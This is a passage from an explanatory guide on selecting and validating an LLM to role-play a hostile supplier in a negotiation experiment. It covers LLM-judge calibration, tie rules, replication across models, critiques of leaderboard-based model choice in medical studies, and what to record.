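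Votes from the same person are also correlated, since someone who dislikes sarcasm will mark down the sarcastic model every time. The school avoids this by taking one vote from each of 340 students. Outsiders can't correct for it in Arena's data, because the votes that Moondra and colleagues used don't identify the voter.

The same reasoning applies to the main experiment. Twenty turns in one negotiation produce one final price, so they count as one observation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) likewise repeats each simulation condition 30 times and treats each complete run as one data point.

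### Checking an LLM judge against people

Before relying on an LLM judge, the school has to compare the judge's verdicts with human votes on the same transcripts. *OSCAR* (2026) makes this kind of comparison using 1,689 human votes from MT-bench. It fits one ranking to the human votes and others to LLM verdicts on the same answers, then compares the rankings.

Agreement alone can be misleading. Suppose students split 200 decisive votes equally between Gemma and gpt-oss-120b, and the judge agrees with 160 of them, or 80%. If all 40 disagreements favour Gemma, the judge gives it 140 wins, or 70%, although students preferred it only half the time. The school should therefore compare the judge's win rate for each model with the students' win rate.

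It could subtract this 20-point error from the judge's verdicts on 800 further pairs. The corrected win rate would have a margin of error of about 6 points, only slightly smaller than the 7 points from the 200 human votes alone. A judge with this level of agreement saves very little human work on a close comparison.

How well people agree with each other is a useful benchmark for a model's judgements. Jung and colleagues checked whether language models could recognise answers that took sides in political disputes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models' majority verdict scored 0.73 against the human majority, while the three people scored 0.58 among themselves. Part of the difference arises because majorities are steadier than individuals. The check included all 139 answers that the models had labelled as taking sides, plus an equal number of others. The school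 could likewise check every answer labelled a failure and an equal number of others, because a random sample might include only a few failures.

The judge shouldn't come from the same model family as a candidate. LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, according to Arena (2026). *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of this apparent favouritism may be ordinary error, because a judge that got a question wrong may also fail to identify its own answer as the bad one. Either way, the school should avoid judges from Google and OpenAI here.

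A model judge is more useful for removing weak candidates than for ranking close ones. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, wide gaps between models mostly remained when the judge was replaced with one from another family, but small gaps at the top were less stable, so people should decide between the last two candidates.

### When no model wins

The school has already decided that a win rate between 40% and 60% makes no practical difference. With 200 effective votes, the result could lead to one of these decisions.

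| Gemma's win rate | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 59% to 73% | Choose Gemma if it passes the failure check |
| 56% | 49% to 63% | Undecided: use the tie-breakers and report this |
| 52% | 45% to 59% | Treat the models as equal and use the tie-breakers |

If the school keeps adding votes after a result of 56% until one model wins, it is more likely to declare a false winner. Checking the result four times along the way raises that chance from 5% to about 13%. If the school wants the option of a second round, it should plan one in advance and use a stricter threshold.

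It should also fix the order of the tie-breakers beforehand. Failures come first here, because a supplier that reveals its limit ruins the student's result. Licence, memory and speed come next. Cost is another reasonable tie-breaker. In *CuBEs* (2026), the researchers compared seven models for simulating users and chose Gemini 3 Flash because it scored close to the best at the lowest cost.

If both models fail too often, the school shouldn't use the better one just because it won. It could instead rewrite the brief, shorten the negotiation or rent a server for a larger model.

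### Repeat the main result on other models

Suppose the school chooses Gemma and finds that students who took the lesson pay $4,000 less on average. The lesson might work on hostile suppliers in general, or Gemma might give in to polite people. The school can check by repeating the experiment with gpt-oss-120b and a third model from another maker, such as Olmo 3.1 32B, which needs about 64 gigabytes.

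If the lesson saves a similar amount with all three, the result doesn't depend on the choice of Gemma. If it saves nothing with one of them, the school should report that and read the transcripts to find out why. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* repeats its experiments on three models besides GPT-5.2 for the same reason.

Three models may still share a fault, since all were trained to be helpful assistants and may reward politeness more than people do. The school would need at least a small trial with actors or real negotiators to claim that the lesson works on human suppliers.

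### Published studies that cite a rank

Medical researchers have used leaderboards to choose models in several ways. *Evaluating chatbots in psychiatry* started with the top ten models on LMArena, removed those with restricted availability, and used the rest to identify seven leading companies. It then tested 26 of those companies' models, including some as old as Claude 2. The ranking is a fair reason to include those companies because it shows that their models were popular, but it doesn't show that the models knew psychiatry, which is what the study tested.

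In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Cervical Cancer Management*, the researchers chose models by their AlpacaEval win rates and by what their computers could run. They described Mistral-7B-v0.2 as the strongest open model on the list that could run on consumer computers, which supports choosing it as a good general model for modest hardware. Their expected ranking of the medical models has weaker support, because they gave HuatuoGPT and QiZhenGPT the ranks of different versions, the general models Baichuan2-7B-Chat and ChatGLM 6B.

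*Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* compared four of the "highest rated" models with Llama 3 8B, an open model that the researchers' own computers could run. High ratings and limited hardware are both reasons to include a model in a comparison. But Llama 3 8B is small as well as open, so a gap between it and the others wouldn't show that open models are worse at diagnosis.

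A stronger justification can come from screening models for what the task requires, without using a leaderboard. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* needed an open-weight model that could interview simulated patients for up to ten turns and request test results. The paper screened candidates for reliable conversation, correct tool calls and sufficient context, chose GLM-4.5-Air after rejecting several others, and gave the reasons. It later evaluated gpt-oss, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 too. The screening supports the claim that GLM-4.5-Air could do the job, and the added models let readers see how far the results depend on that choice.

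### A weak and a strong justification

A weak justification for the school's choice might read:

> We used Gemma 4 because it is one of the highest-ranked open models on Arena.

It doesn't identify the size, the category or the date, and gives no reason to think that Arena's voters wanted a hostile supplier. With the invented results from this example, a strong one might read:

> We needed an open-weight model that could play a hostile supplier for 20 turns on one 80 GB card. On 18 November 2026, we shortlisted two tied Gemma 4 models from the Arena category closest to our task, and added gpt-oss-120b because it had imitated users well in earlier research. We dropped Gemma 4 26B A4B after it revealed its price limit in 6 of 20 pilot conversations. In a blind test, 340 students compared the other two across 120 scenarios. Gemma 4 31B won 52% of 240 decisive votes (95% interval 45% to 59%),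 a result we had agreed in advance to treat as a tie. We chose Gemma 4 31B because it failed in 3% of conversations, against 10% for gpt-oss-120b. The lesson had a similar effect when we repeated the experiment with gpt-oss-120b and Olmo 3.1 32B. We have not tested whether any of these models behaves like a human supplier.

Two of the models reached the shortlist because of their Arena rank, but the rank played no further part in the choice. A reader who distrusts Arena can ignore it and still judge the choice by the test.

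### What to record

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, settings and host, as in the earlier version checklist, plus the licence and hardware |
| Ranking | Site, category, date, score, margin, rank spread, and whether style control was on |
| Test | Scenarios, number of voters, wins, losses, ties and failures |
| Rules | Requirements, smallest lead that matters, and tie-breakers, with the date of each decision |

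The date of the ranking matters because Arena sometimes recalculates old scores. In May 2026, Arena began adding votes from the previous three months to its leaderboards and warned that scores might shift slightly. In July, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four other leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. But Arena has published the full history of its leaderboards since April 2026, so a reader who knows the category and date can look up the ranking the school used.
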